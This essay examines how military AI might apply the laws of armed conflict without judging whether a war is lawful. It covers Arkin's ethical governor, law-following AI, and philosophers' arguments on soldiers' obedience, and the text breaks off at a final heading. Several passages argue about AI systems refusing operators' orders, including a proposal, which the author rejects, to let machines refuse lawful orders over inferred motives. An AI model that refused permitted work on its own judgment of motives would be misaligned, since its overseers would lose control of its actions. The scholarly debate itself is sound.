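# Military AI that obeys the rules of conduct and leaves the decision for war to governments

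## The two sets of rules about war and what soldiers are asked to judge

International law has two sets of rules about war. *Jus ad bellum* governs when a state may resort to armed force. *Jus in bello*, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties may use force once fighting has begun. Lawyers assess the two separately, and a state can break either while obeying the other.

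Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find targets, plan operations and, in some cases, fire weapons. Developers must decide which of the two bodies of rules, if either, such a system will apply. One proposal is a conduct-only system, which refuses orders that breach jus in bello (the rules of conduct in war) but does not assess whether the war itself is lawful or just. Governments, parliaments and the United Nations would continue to make that judgment. This arrangement resembles the position of an ordinary soldier under existing law.

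### When a state may fight, and how

The main source of jus ad bellum is the Charter of the United Nations (1945). Article 2(4) prohibits member states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows two exceptions. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, against an armed attack. Under Article 42, the Security Council, the UN body responsible for peace and security, may use military force when it considers that sanctions and other peaceful pressure would not be enough.

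All three provisions applied when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The invasion broke the ban on force, and the breach was serious enough to make it a war of aggression. Kuwait had the right to fight back and to ask other states for help. In November 1990 the Security Council authorized states working with Kuwait to drive Iraq out by force if it did not leave.

Jus in bello governs conduct in a war, however the war began, mainly through three principles. Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids attacking even a military target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the practical duties that make the other two principles workable, such as verifying the target, choosing a weapon and time that will harm fewer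 civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

Suppose an air force wants to destroy an ammunition depot beside a school. The depot is a military objective, so a crew that aims at it respects the rule of distinction. But on a weekday morning, the likely deaths of pupils could well be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying some shells. At night, with a smaller bomb, the same strike may be lawful. To judge this, the planner needs to know about the building, the blast and the school timetable, but not which country started the war.

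Jus in bello binds both sides equally. The preamble to the First Additional Protocol of 1977, one of the main treaties on the conduct of war, rules out any difference in protection based on the causes for which the parties fight. In 1990 an Iraqi gunner could lawfully shell a Kuwaiti barracks but not a working Kuwaiti hospital, and the same two rules applied to a gunner on the other side. The practical reason is that nearly every government at war claims to be the wronged party. If the law protected only the wronged party's people, each side would feel free to deny protection to the other.

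### Who answers for an illegal war

Criminal law follows the same split. Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, defines the crime of aggression. The text, reproduced in AJAR's *Crime of aggression*, limits the crime to people "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action, and to acts that are manifest violations of the UN Charter. A head of government who orders an invasion may therefore be guilty of aggression, but a corporal who takes part in it is not.

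Lawyers call aggression a leadership crime. Criminal law usually reaches helpers as well as principals, so a prosecutor might have argued that a soldier aided and abetted his president's aggression. To prevent this, delegates in a working group of the ICC Assembly of States Parties, the body of the court's member governments, considered a clause that would limit every form of participation to people with that kind of control. States later agreed on such a clause as an amendment to Article 25. The ILA American Branch (2011), the US chapter of an international association of lawyers, concluded that the definition would therefore never cover ordinary soldiers.

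Military officers can also be leaders in this sense. The United States has not joined the court, but if it had, or if it had written the crime into its own law, senior American officers could be prosecuted alongside civilian leaders for waging an unlawful war, according to *The Burden That Should Not Be Theirs* (VanLandingham, 2026). The troops under them would still bear no criminal responsibility for the war.

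The law does not count every killing in an illegal war as murder, even though every shot serves an unlawful end. VanLandingham, a law professor and retired Air Force lawyer, illustrates this with a hypothetical American invasion of Greenland, a Danish territory, without the approval of Congress. In her view, the invasion would violate both the US Constitution and international law, but an American F-16 crew that killed Danish soldiers there would have acted lawfully. The crew would become criminals only by breaching jus in bello, for instance by bombing Danish civilians on purpose.

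The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Foreword to Selective Conscientious Objection*, describes this immunity as a kind of bargain. Soldiers who follow the rules of conduct escape punishment for having fought and can expect humane treatment as prisoners, no matter how criminal their war is. Soldiers who break the rules lose the immunity. Without the bargain, everyone fighting for the aggressor would be a criminal from the first day of the war and would have less reason to spare civilians after that.

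### What a soldier must refuse

When a leader starts a war, the law of orders binds the soldiers who fight in it. In the United States, a soldier must obey lawful orders or risk court-martial, and courts presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. Anyone who disobeys therefore does so at his own risk. At trial, he must show that the order was unlawful, and the military judge decides the point rather than the panel of service members who act as the jury, as Chief Judge Crawford (2001) held in *United States v. New*.

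The only exception to the presumption is a patently unlawful order, one that any person of ordinary understanding would know to be criminal. A soldier must refuse such an order. VanLandingham's examples are orders to kill a sleeping detainee, to murder villagers as American troops did at My Lai in Vietnam, and to shoot a peaceful protester in Chicago.

US military law enforces the duty to refuse unlawful orders indirectly. *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, by the lawyer Dan Maurer (2026), points out that the law has no exact definition of an unlawful order and no separate penalty for failing to disobey one. Instead, a soldier who carries out an unlawful order is liable for the crime itself, and following orders is no defense if he knew the order was unlawful or if an ordinary person would have known. An order can also be lawful but immoral, and according to *Governing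 Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency* (Maurer 2024), immorality alone gives a soldier no legal ground for refusing it.

The United States carried out at least 35 strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific in 2025. Maurer reports that most expert commentators concluded the strikes were illegal. But a drone operator who receives an order to carry out such a strike, through the proper chain of command and for a military mission, would find nothing in the official trial manual's account of lawful orders to mark it as unlawful, let alone patently so. Maurer thinks that an officer who is ordered to kill the shipwrecked survivors of a strike, however, should disobey. Press reports in November 2025 suggested that something like this had happened, though Maurer treated them as unconfirmed when he wrote. The operator can recognize an order to kill survivors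 as a crime from the order alone, but would have to work through presidential powers, murder statutes and treaties to judge the order to strike the boat.

An order to go to war is normally one of the hard cases. VanLandingham argues that the hypothetical Greenland order would be unlawful but would not direct anyone to commit a crime, so soldiers would have no duty to refuse it, and only those who did refuse would face legal risk. VanLandingham, whose main complaint is that Congress has stopped using its war powers, sees this as a reason not to expect soldiers to stop an illegal war.

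Senior officers have somewhat more room to oppose a war. They learn of it early and understand the law better, and VanLandingham wants them to object during the planning or retire before the order comes. Maurer notes that the articles on disobedience cover orders from superior commissioned officers and other members of the armed forces, and the president is neither. A general who refused a lawful order directly from the president might therefore be very hard to convict of disobedience, though the president could still remove the general immediately.

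### Soldiers who took the question to court

Michael New, an Army medic, learned in 1995 that his unit would join a UN peacekeeping force in Macedonia. He refused to wear the UN shoulder patch and cap, and a court-martial gave him a bad-conduct discharge. He had argued in part that the uniform order was unlawful because the deployment was unlawful. He claimed the president had misrepresented a combat mission as a noncombatant one and so avoided needing congressional approval. The military judge found the uniform order lawful and would not rule on the deployment, which he called a political question, meaning one that courts leave to the elected branches.

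Crawford and her colleagues on the highest military court upheld the conviction in 2001, and a federal appeals court let it stand five years later. Judge Williams (2006), in *United States ex rel. New v. Rumsfeld*, wrote for the appeals court that a soldier has no "self-help remedy of disobedience". He conceded that the same use of the political question doctrine might be highly contestable elsewhere, but the threat to military discipline decided the matter for him.

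A dispute over peacekeeping insignia and American statutes is weak evidence of how a court would treat refusal to join a war of aggression. The older cases that Crawford relied on are more relevant. In 1967 the highest military court heard the case of soldiers who had refused to board a car on the way to Vietnam and argued that American involvement there was illegal. The court noted that the Supreme Court would not consider challenges to the president's use of forces abroad. Two years later it upheld the conviction of an Air Force captain who had refused to train pilots on an aircraft in use over Vietnam, and called it "unthinkable and unworkable" for soldiers to choose which orders to obey. In the case of Captain Huet-Vaughn, who disobeyed orders during the Gulf War, the court drew almost the same distinction that a conduct-only system would need. It held that the "Nuremberg defense", the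 claim that a soldier has to refuse unlawful orders, covers individual acts committed in wartime and not the government's decision to wage war.

Captain Nathan Smith challenged the American war against the Islamic State in court without disobeying any orders. He was an intelligence officer at the campaign's headquarters in Kuwait, and he thought the war was justified, but he believed that Congress had not authorized it. In 2016 he sued for a declaration to that effect, arguing that supporting an illegal war would make him break his oath to the Constitution.

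In *Smith v. Obama* (2016), Judge Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the suit for two reasons. Smith had no standing, since his discomfort was not a concrete personal injury, and the legality of the campaign was a political question. She wrote that there is "no right, let alone a duty" to disobey orders merely because one doubts that Congress authorized the wider war. A contrary rule, she thought, would leave each service member to decide which orders to follow. Some Vietnam-era courts had accepted that soldiers could sue when the war put their own lives or liberty at stake, and she found that reasoning persuasive, but Smith had made no such claim. She did not decide whether the campaign was lawful, as Just Security's *Judge Kollar-Kotelly dismisses Captain Smith’s suit* stressed at the time.

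In *Smith v. Trump* (2018), the D.C. Circuit vacated her 2016 order because the case had become moot when Smith left the Army. Writers still quote the line about "no right, let alone a duty", but it has no force as precedent. The military decisions her ruling drew on do not depend on it.

The judges in all of these cases declined to rule on whether the war or deployment was lawful. VanLandingham thinks that military courts have confused the question of whether a court may rule on a war with the question of whether an order to join it is lawful. That criticism seems right to the extent that a court's refusal to rule on a war is no evidence that the war is legal. It does little to help the soldier, though, because he cannot get a court to confirm his reading of the law before he refuses, and he may well be convicted afterwards.

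### The moral dispute

Philosophers disagree about whether soldiers *should* be free of the question of whether their war is just. Traditionalists hold that soldiers who fight by the rules do no wrong, whatever their cause. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known modern statement of this view. Some traditionalists argue that the principles of jus ad bellum apply only to states and their leaders. Others put all responsibility on whoever gives the command, so that the soldier is, in Augustine's image, a sword in another man's hand. Revisionists hold that soldiers do wrong if the cause is unjust. McMahan, a leading revisionist, imagines a soldier who is under no threat and kills defenders only because they stand in the way of an unjust aim. The defenders have done nothing wrong, and he finds it difficult to see how killing them could be permissible. Unlike a sword, a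 soldier can deliberate about an act, and so cannot hand all responsibility for it to someone else. Yet McMahan accepts the legal immunity of soldiers as a sensible incentive in the world as it is. A revisionist about morality can therefore still favor laws that apply regardless of the cause, and perhaps machines that ignore the cause too.

### Military AI and four ways to build it

Military AI ranges from decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets and plans while a person gives the order, to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department launched in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage, began as decision-support software. Some autonomous weapons are decades old. The Phalanx gun on many warships can, in its automatic mode, detect an incoming missile and fire on it without a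 sailor's command. Drones that steer themselves toward a target chosen by a person fall between the two types.

The effect of a military AI's refusal depends on the system's role. If a decision-support system leaves a target off its list or attaches a warning, the officer can still go ahead with the attack. If an autonomous weapon refuses to fire, there may be no time for anyone to step in.

Four designs are possible across this range. The simplest obeys every order. A conduct-only system refuses orders that breach jus in bello but does not consider whether the war itself is just or lawful. A flagging system also refuses such orders, and it reports, delays or refuses when a war is manifestly illegal, meaning its illegality is clear on public facts and not open to reasonable legal dispute. A cause-judging system decides for itself whether a war is just or lawful before taking part, and any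 sensible version would also apply the rules of conduct.

The conduct-only design is the closest to the human soldier, but it differs in two ways. A soldier must refuse only patently unlawful orders, while a conduct-only system would refuse any order it assessed as a breach of jus in bello, including errors of proportionality that a corporal could not be expected to notice. McMahan's bargain also doesn't apply to software. Soldiers spare civilians partly to keep their immunity from prosecution, but the threat of prison can't deter a machine, so anyone who wants it to ignore whether the war's cause is just needs another reason.

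The table applies the four designs to the depot and the school. In the first case, an invading army bombs the depot at night, with little risk to civilians. In the second, a country defending itself against invasion deliberately bombs the school during lessons.

| Design | Lawful strike in an illegal war (the invader bombs the depot) | Unlawful strike in a lawful war (the defender bombs the school) |
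|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | Carries out the strike | Carries out the strike |
| Conduct-only | Carries out the strike | Refuses |
| Flagging | Reports, delays or refuses if the war is manifestly illegal; otherwise carries out the strike | Refuses |
| Cause-judging | Refuses if it judges the war unjust or unlawful | Refuses, because the strike breaches the rules of conduct |

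## What a system limited to the rules of conduct would check

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked out an early design for a conduct-only system with funding from the US Army. Its central part is software that sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapons. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype. The software is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits.

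The design starts from two conditions, which Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin* sets out in an account of his 2009 book. An attack must not conflict with any law of war, and the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when its members may fire, must require it. If the law permits an attack but no order requires it, the robot does not fire.

### The ethical governor, step by step

The researchers ran the prototype in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs found an enemy convoy close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The drone's control software proposed an attack, as it did for every enemy target it identified, and the governor had to permit or block it.

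The governor first converted sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the authorized zone". The design also calls for a certainty score for each identification. If the score falls below a threshold set before the mission, the drone may not attack, though it can maneuver for a better look.

The governor then compared the statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and apply on every mission, while others come from the rules of engagement for that mission. Each is a short logical formula, and a single match blocks the attack. In a second scenario, based on a 2006 news report from Afghanistan, enemy fighters had gathered in a cemetery for a funeral. The governor matched "target identified" and "target near a cultural landmark" to the rule protecting cultural property, and the drone did not fire.

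No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, so the governor searched for an order that required the attack. It found an order to engage enemy convoys.

The last check was the estimate of civilian harm. The governor started with the most effective weapon and searched the positions from which the drone could release it. It ruled out any position that would break a prohibition, such as one that would damage the hospital, and estimated the deaths and damage for the rest. The amount of harm it allowed depended on the target's military importance, rated from one to five. It allowed no collateral damage at level one, a little at level two, a moderate amount at levels three and four, and a high amount at level five. The researchers called these values purely hypothetical. The governor found a release point for a bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it gave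 permission to fire.

The governor permits an attack if the target is identified, no prohibition matches, at least one order requires the attack, and the expected harm is within the limit. If any of these conditions is not met, the governor blocks the weapon and reports the reason to the planning software and the operator.

A person can overrule the governor in either direction, but the design in Arkin, Wagner and Duncan's *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009) makes it easier to stop an attack than to force one. A single operator can cancel permission at once. Firing against the governor's decision takes two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator must first read an explanation of each rule the attack would break and tick it off. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and, the researchers propose, to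 international authorities.

Arkin and colleagues also asked whether a lethal robot has a responsibility to refuse an unethical order, and answered with "an unequivocal yes". That answer is hard to reconcile with letting officers override the refusal. They saw this difficulty and suggested that it might be wise to leave the override out, so that the system could err only by not firing. A conduct-only system can truly refuse an order only if it has no override. Otherwise it can only warn officers insistently, and those who ignore the warning take responsibility for the attack.

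None of these steps involves the cause of the war. In a chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin stated explicitly that commanders define the mission and the soldier or robot carries it out within the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

### What came after the governor

Arkin's long report on the governor project, quoted in Schneier (2008), *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, described its own first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The prototype assumed that a robot could tell fighters from civilians in the confusion of battle. Its developers called this a major assumption, and it is probably the hardest part of the problem. People also disagree about how far such checks could be tested outside a simulator. Paul Hyman, a science and technology writer, could not find out whether the Defense Department meant to use the design.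 Arkin told him that researchers hand in a project and get little or no feedback.

Other researchers took up the idea, mostly away from the battlefield. In the UNODA chapter, Arkin described work at the US Naval Postgraduate School on unmanned undersea vehicles that search an area while keeping out of forbidden zones. A British group was developing ways to prove formally that an unmanned civil aircraft would choose the most ethical plan available. Researchers had also adapted the governor for a small robot that steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver go wrong. Arkin thought battlefield use was probably a decade or two away.

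The main technical objection is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, an essay sympathetic to Arkin, accepts the objection and concedes that parts of his architecture are dated. Its author would add machine learning so that a weapon develops good habits from experience, somewhat as a child does. Arkin replies that nobody could then reconstruct why the machine fired or reliably predict when it would.

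### Law-following AI

Language models have changed this dispute because they can read a statute and reason about it without a programmer first turning it into formulas. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, builds a much broader proposal on that ability. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert. They propose that when such agents do high-stakes work, especially for governments, they should comply with a broad set of laws and refuse to break them for anyone.

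Today the law binds the people who build, own or use an AI system, but not the system itself. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, compare telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow to do so, because there is no law for either to follow. They propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but need not have rights.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan contrast law-following AI with "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to the people they serve and have no built-in legal limits. Their example comes from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 Supreme Court case on presidential immunity, in which she imagined a president ordering the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and would fear prison if they obeyed. AI henchmen would not fear prison,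 and so might carry out an order that, one hopes, no human soldier would. To prevent this, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to fund government AI agents only if they follow the law, and to make the government prove that they do before deploying them.

In the proposal, the two authors insist on law-following agents for the government's coercive powers at home, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. Foreign wars were not their main concern. They leave open which laws an agent must follow and what it should do when the law is unclear. Whether a military AI is a conduct-only system depends on which laws it must follow.

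### Why the exclusion has to be explicit

Suppose the US military bought a law-following agent and told it to refuse unlawful orders. The law includes the UN Charter, a treaty binding on the United States, and the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. If a president, without Congress's approval, ordered the invasion of Greenland that VanLandingham imagines, an agent asked to schedule the refueling aircraft would find the order unlawful under both. It would refuse, even though the human pilots would have no duty to refuse.

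If the agent instead had only the duties of a person in the same job, it would schedule the aircraft, because existing law does not hold a scheduler responsible for the war. O'Keefe and colleagues lean toward this version when they describe duties about as broad as those that apply to humans. But they also want agents to refuse illegal actions in general, which supports the broader instruction. Even under the narrower one, an agent near the top of the chain of command would have to consider whether the war is legal, because an agent that plans an invasion for a head of government is doing the work of someone who could be guilty of aggression.

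Reforms meant for human soldiers could have the same effect. Maurer has drafted a definition of "unlawful order" for Congress to add to military law. It covers any order that directs a violation of a US treaty or is contrary to the Constitution, including the powers it gives each branch of government. The definition would help soldiers, who now have to guess which orders are unlawful. But a machine that refused every order the definition covers would have to check whether Congress had approved the war.

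The problem gets worse if software looks up the law as it acts. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose tying each AI agent to a machine-readable legal document. One of its clauses would apply whatever statutes, regulations and court decisions are in force at the moment of each act. For defense, they propose making the mission plan itself such a document. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation. A drone that applied this statute literally might ground itself after 60 days if Congress had not authorized the operation.

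Anyone who wants a conduct-only system therefore has to write the exclusion into its instructions. A workable version might read: "Refuse any order that would breach the rules on how force may be used. Do not consider whether the resort to force was lawful, or whether the right authority approved it." The exclusion has to be defined by subject, because the same legal text often covers both conduct and the resort to force. The Rome Statute, for instance, defines war crimes in Article 8, which the system must apply, and aggression in Article 8 bis, which it must ignore.

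### How readily a machine should refuse

Even within the rules of conduct, states set different thresholds for refusing an order. Grimal and Pollard compare two of them in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. German practice goes further than the American rule on patently unlawful orders by also requiring an order to be compatible with human dignity and useful to the service. They think it would be unwise simply to copy the human rule into machines, because a machine might catch mistakes a soldier would miss.

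Grimal and Pollard base their argument on the duty to take all feasible precautions under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol. If an AI system can check a target better than a staff officer can, using it is a feasible precaution, and a commander who leaves it switched off may be breaking the law. They also argue that commanders will eventually have to respect the machine's refusals. They would divide the work among several subsystems, each making a single determination, and would have the machine continuously reassess the target and the likely civilian harm. Their model is an aircraft's anti-stall system, which automatically corrects a pilot's error, though they acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of the entire Boeing 737 Max fleet in 2019.

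The case for consulting the machine is stronger than the case for always obeying it, because a commander may have newer information, such as a report from ten minutes ago that the residents of a building have left. Still, a mistaken refusal usually delays or prevents an attack, whereas mistakenly overriding a refusal kills civilians. That seems a good reason to make refusals hard to override, at least when the disagreement is about civilian harm and the attack can wait.

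Grimal and Pollard would also let the machine reject some *lawful* orders if it detected that they were motivated by a human failing such as revenge. A conduct-only system should not do this. A gunner who hates the enemy can still hit a lawful target by lawful means. If a machine may refuse a lawful attack because of the reasons behind it, it is hard to explain why it should ignore the government's reasons for the war.

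### Two strikes through the same checks

Suppose one country invades another without legal justification. At night, one of the invader's drones receives an order to bomb a barracks where 200 defending soldiers are asleep. The nearest houses are well outside the blast. Sleeping soldiers are lawful targets unless they are wounded or have surrendered.

The defending country is acting in lawful self-defense. Its drone receives an order to bomb an apartment block in an occupied town because two enemy soldiers are directing artillery fire from the roof. The block is full of families, and the drone carries only large bombs.

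| Check | Invader's strike on the barracks | Defender's strike on the apartment block |
|---|---|---|
| Has the system identified a lawful target? | Yes, the sleeping soldiers | Yes, the two soldiers on the roof |
| Does a prohibition match? | No | No, since the defender is not aiming at the residents |
| Do the rules of engagement require the attack? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the expected civilian harm within the limit? | Yes, the system expects none | No, dozens of residents would probably die |
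| Result | Permission to fire | Attack blocked |

The invader's strike passes every check and kills 200 people who were defending their country. The defender's strike fails the checks, although the artillery fire from that roof is part of a crime against its people. The justice of the defender's cause does not affect this result, but if the defender had a small missile that could hit the roof without killing the families below, the governor would find that option and permit it.

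The comparison of harm and advantage is neutral in the same way. If destroying the barracks opens the road to the capital, the system counts that as a military advantage, even though the invader has no right to be there. A system that gave the invader's advantages no weight would block nearly everything the invader did, so in practice it would be judging the invader's cause.

### What the government decides before the checks begin

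The checks are less neutral than they look because they depend on information that people supply. In Arkin's prototype, the limit on civilian deaths depends on the target's importance, which the mission's planners decide. If they raise the convoy from level two to level five, the system may be allowed to drop the same bomb where it would do far more damage. Arkin and colleagues recognized how much power this gives to the people who write the rules of engagement and translate them into code, and wanted those people to take explicit responsibility for it.

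The most important of these inputs is whether an armed conflict exists, because the laws of war apply only if one does. Fighting between two states counts automatically, so the laws of war cover the invader's drone over the barracks. When a state fights an armed group, the usual legal test requires fairly intense fighting and a group organized enough to sustain it. If the situation meets that test, soldiers may kill the group's fighters on sight. Otherwise the stricter rules of law enforcement apply, and the state may kill a suspect only as a last resort, to protect someone's life.

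The legality of the American strikes on alleged drug boats since 2025 depends on this point. According to Maurer, the administration claims to follow the laws of armed conflict. Those laws allow it to kill the crews on sight only if the United States is in an armed conflict with the groups they work for and the crews count as fighters. Maurer puts "threat" in quotation marks because the only danger he sees in the boats is the drugs they allegedly carry.

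For one of these boats, the governor's decision depends on the mission data, even when the boat, the crew and the drone video are identical. If the data record an armed conflict and list the crew as enemy fighters, the target is lawful, no prohibition applies and there are no civilians on board to count, so the system permits the strike. If the data record no armed conflict, the same people are criminal suspects, and the system must block the strike unless they are about to kill someone.

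A conduct-only system with the first set of data would still refuse an order to kill shipwrecked survivors, because the governor treats a wounded or surrendering enemy as a noncombatant. Arkin and colleagues based one of their test missions on footage of an American helicopter pilot being told to kill a wounded man. The refusal would help the survivors but not the men killed by the first missile.

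The exclusion does not solve this problem. Whether an armed conflict exists is separate from whether anyone had the right to start it, and the system cannot apply the rules of conduct without knowing whether one exists. If the builder has the system accept the government's answer, a government could make it treat a police matter as a war by changing one entry in the mission data. If the system instead applies the legal test to the facts, it might overrule a president on whether the country is at war. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list as unsettled the closely related question of whether a law-following requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. Contracts that let the military put AI to "any lawful use" also leave room for dispute over whose reading of the law counts.

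A sensible minimum would be to record the classification as a separate entry, with the reasons and the name of the official who approved it, and to block the system from firing if the entry is blank. Later investigators would then at least know whom to ask, though the entry would not guarantee an honest answer. Maurer recounts that in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying that they would be "roadblocks". Senior military lawyers still objected to the boat strikes, but the strikes went ahead.

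## The argument from democratic authority and accountability

A conduct-only system permits the invader's drone to bomb the barracks, and anyone who builds such a system has to explain why that is acceptable. The most serious explanation is that the decision for war belongs to the public and its elected officials, and that nobody below them should take it from them. Philosophers have developed this argument in detail for human soldiers, and it can hold for machines only if it holds for soldiers.

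### A jailer who knows the verdict is wrong

The political philosopher David Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), starts with the example of Jason, a jailer who has watched a trial on television. The jury overlooked evidence that cleared the defendant, and Jason can see that the man is innocent. But the court followed fair rules and the jurors did their honest best. Jason could let the man escape his 20-year sentence. Estlund thinks Jason ought to keep him locked up.

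Some readers will disagree, so Estlund offers a second case. In it, the prisoner did embezzle $1,000 but was sentenced to 20 years, when anything over five would be indefensible. Estlund expects few people to think the jailer should quietly release him after five years, even though the jailer knows that from then on he is imprisoning a man who ought to be free.

Estlund shows that the jailer's duty depends on the trial by imagining a case without one. Citizens vote on whom to lock up, each following personal likes and grudges, and the defendant gets a vote too. The procedure is fair because everyone counts equally, but nobody is trying to find out who is guilty. A jailer who received prisoners this way could not claim that someone else had dealt with the question of guilt. To bind the jailer, a procedure therefore needs what Estlund calls epistemic value, a tendency to get the answer right,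 even though it will sometimes fail.

Estlund also imagines Elizabeth, an executioner in Texas, whose job is harder than Jason's. An honest jury has wrongly sentenced a man to death, and she could rig the switch to fail. Estlund argues that if the death penalty can ever be just, she ought to carry out the sentence. McMahan had already rejected this kind of argument, arguing that no institution can make it permissible to execute someone known to be innocent. Estlund answers that 20 years in prison is terrible too, and that anyone who excuses the jailer but not the executioner must explain why death makes the difference. One explanation is that a court can release a prisoner if the mistake is discovered. Estlund sets this aside by assuming that nobody will ever correct the verdict, but governments do sometimes discover that a war was a mistake, when it is too late to help the people killed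 in it.

The argument for soldiers then runs as follows:

1. A jailer ought to carry out a sentence that he knows is mistaken if it comes from a fair trial.
2. The reason is that other people have made an honest and competent effort to punish only the guilty.
3. The same holds when the punishment is death.
4. A democracy can make a comparable effort to fight only just wars.
5. So if such a democracy makes an honest mistake and orders its soldiers into an unjust war, they ought to fight.

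Estlund supports the fourth premise with an idea from Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian. Vitoria thought that a king deciding alone would make mistakes, and should therefore consult the many and the wise. Estlund agrees, but asks who would pick the wise. Catholics might nominate the Pope's advisers, while John Stuart Mill might have chosen the educated. Since reasonable people will never agree on who the wise are, Estlund prefers a procedure that has some tendency to get things right without ranking citizens. Unlike Vitoria, who thought that proper consultation should remove the soldier's doubts, Estlund holds that a soldier may remain convinced, with good reason, that the war is unjust, and still have to fight in it.

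The fourth premise is the weakest. A defendant has a lawyer, a presumption of innocence and rules that keep out bad evidence, but when a parliament debates an invasion, nobody in the room represents the people it may decide to kill. Estlund wants the debate to be adversarial, with dissent and protest, for much the same reason that trials are. But protesters, unlike a defense lawyer, have no duty to take part.

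### The conditions on obedience

Estlund's conclusion depends on two conditions. The first, which he calls the honest mistake standard, requires that the government reached its decision through legal procedures and open public debate, and that the system as a whole has a visible tendency to go to war only when war is just. Warning signs include tight restrictions on debate, a public that cannot learn the relevant facts, deep corruption or deception, and a political system that heavily favors the people most eager to fight. All politics has some of these faults, so he does not treat any one of them as decisive.

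The second condition limits how wrong the government may be. An order loses its authority if the war is "not even close" to what would be just on the facts the government claims, or if those claims are far from any reasonable reading of the evidence. Estlund calls the space inside these limits the range of error.

He applies both conditions to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. For simplicity, he supposes that the war was just only if Iraq had weapons of mass destruction or was a critical supporter of dangerous terrorists, and that the American political system met the honest mistake standard. A soldier who has good reason to think that Iraq was no threat must still fight if the government's contrary view was wrong but not too unreasonable. If that view was utterly irrational or a pretense, she may, and perhaps must, refuse.

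Nazi Germany fails the first condition completely. Walzer excused Erwin Rommel, one of Hitler's generals, as a loyal servant who fought by the rules. Estlund does not excuse him, because Rommel had no decent reason to believe that anyone in the German government was making sure that its wars were just. Estlund expects less of privates, who find this harder to judge and are less likely to have an acceptable alternative to obeying.

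Obedience also allows protest. The jailer may contest the verdict before carrying it out, and he may resign if he gives due notice. It is less clear that he may resign on the spot to avoid one order, since his replacements could do the same until nobody was left to carry out the court's decision.

Estlund's soldier must therefore ask two questions that a conduct-only system never checks: whether her government is honestly trying to fight only just wars, and whether its judgment about this war is within the range of error. If both answers are yes, she gives up only the right to act on her own verdict about the war.

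A conduct-only system departs from Estlund in a second way, because he applies the range of error to conduct as well as to the cause. If justice requires three meals a day for prisoners and an officer orders two to save supplies, he thinks the order may still bind. He explicitly denies that the line between the cause and the conduct of a war marks the limit of a soldier's duty to obey. A machine built on his view would therefore obey some orders that slightly breach jus in bello but refuse to join an outrageous war, whereas a conduct-only system would do the opposite in both cases.

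### Renzo's weaker duty

In *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, Massimo Renzo (2018) argues for a weaker duty to obey. A legitimate state's order to fight, he argues, gives soldiers a pro tanto duty, a real duty that a weightier one can override. For example, a man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and finds an injured stranger on the way still has a duty to keep his promise, but his duty to help the stranger outweighs it.

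The philosopher Cheyney Ryan defended the duty to fight by arguing that disobedience would weaken the institutions that protect everyone. Renzo objects that a few refusals never bring down a state. He instead compares orders with promises. One broken promise doesn't endanger the practice of promising, but making the promise still created a duty to keep it. Renzo thinks that a legitimate state's orders likewise create a duty to obey them.

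*Fighting Unjust Wars* (Renzo, 2025) explains where a state gets this power. People who sincerely want to respect each other's rights still disagree about what those rights require, so someone has to set common rules and enforce them. No state could do that if its orders bound people only after they had checked each one for themselves. Soldiers must therefore obey by default, but a soldier can overturn that default if she justifiably believes, with sufficient confidence, that the state has made a mistake. She may then weigh the order against the lives of the people she would help to kill, and those lives will nearly always outweigh it. Otherwise she has to obey, even if the war is in fact unjust.

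She also has to look for mistakes when she has reason to suspect them. She must look harder the more likely a mistake is and the worse the injustice could be. The presumption holds only for a state that is at least minimally just and acts in good faith. A government that knowingly starts an unjust war creates no duty to fight in it, just as promising to commit murder creates no duty to do it.

Estlund would tell a soldier who doubts the case for war against Iraq to fight if the government's mistake was a reasonable one. Renzo would instead tell her to refuse if she was confident enough that the government was mistaken.

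### The victims never accepted the authority

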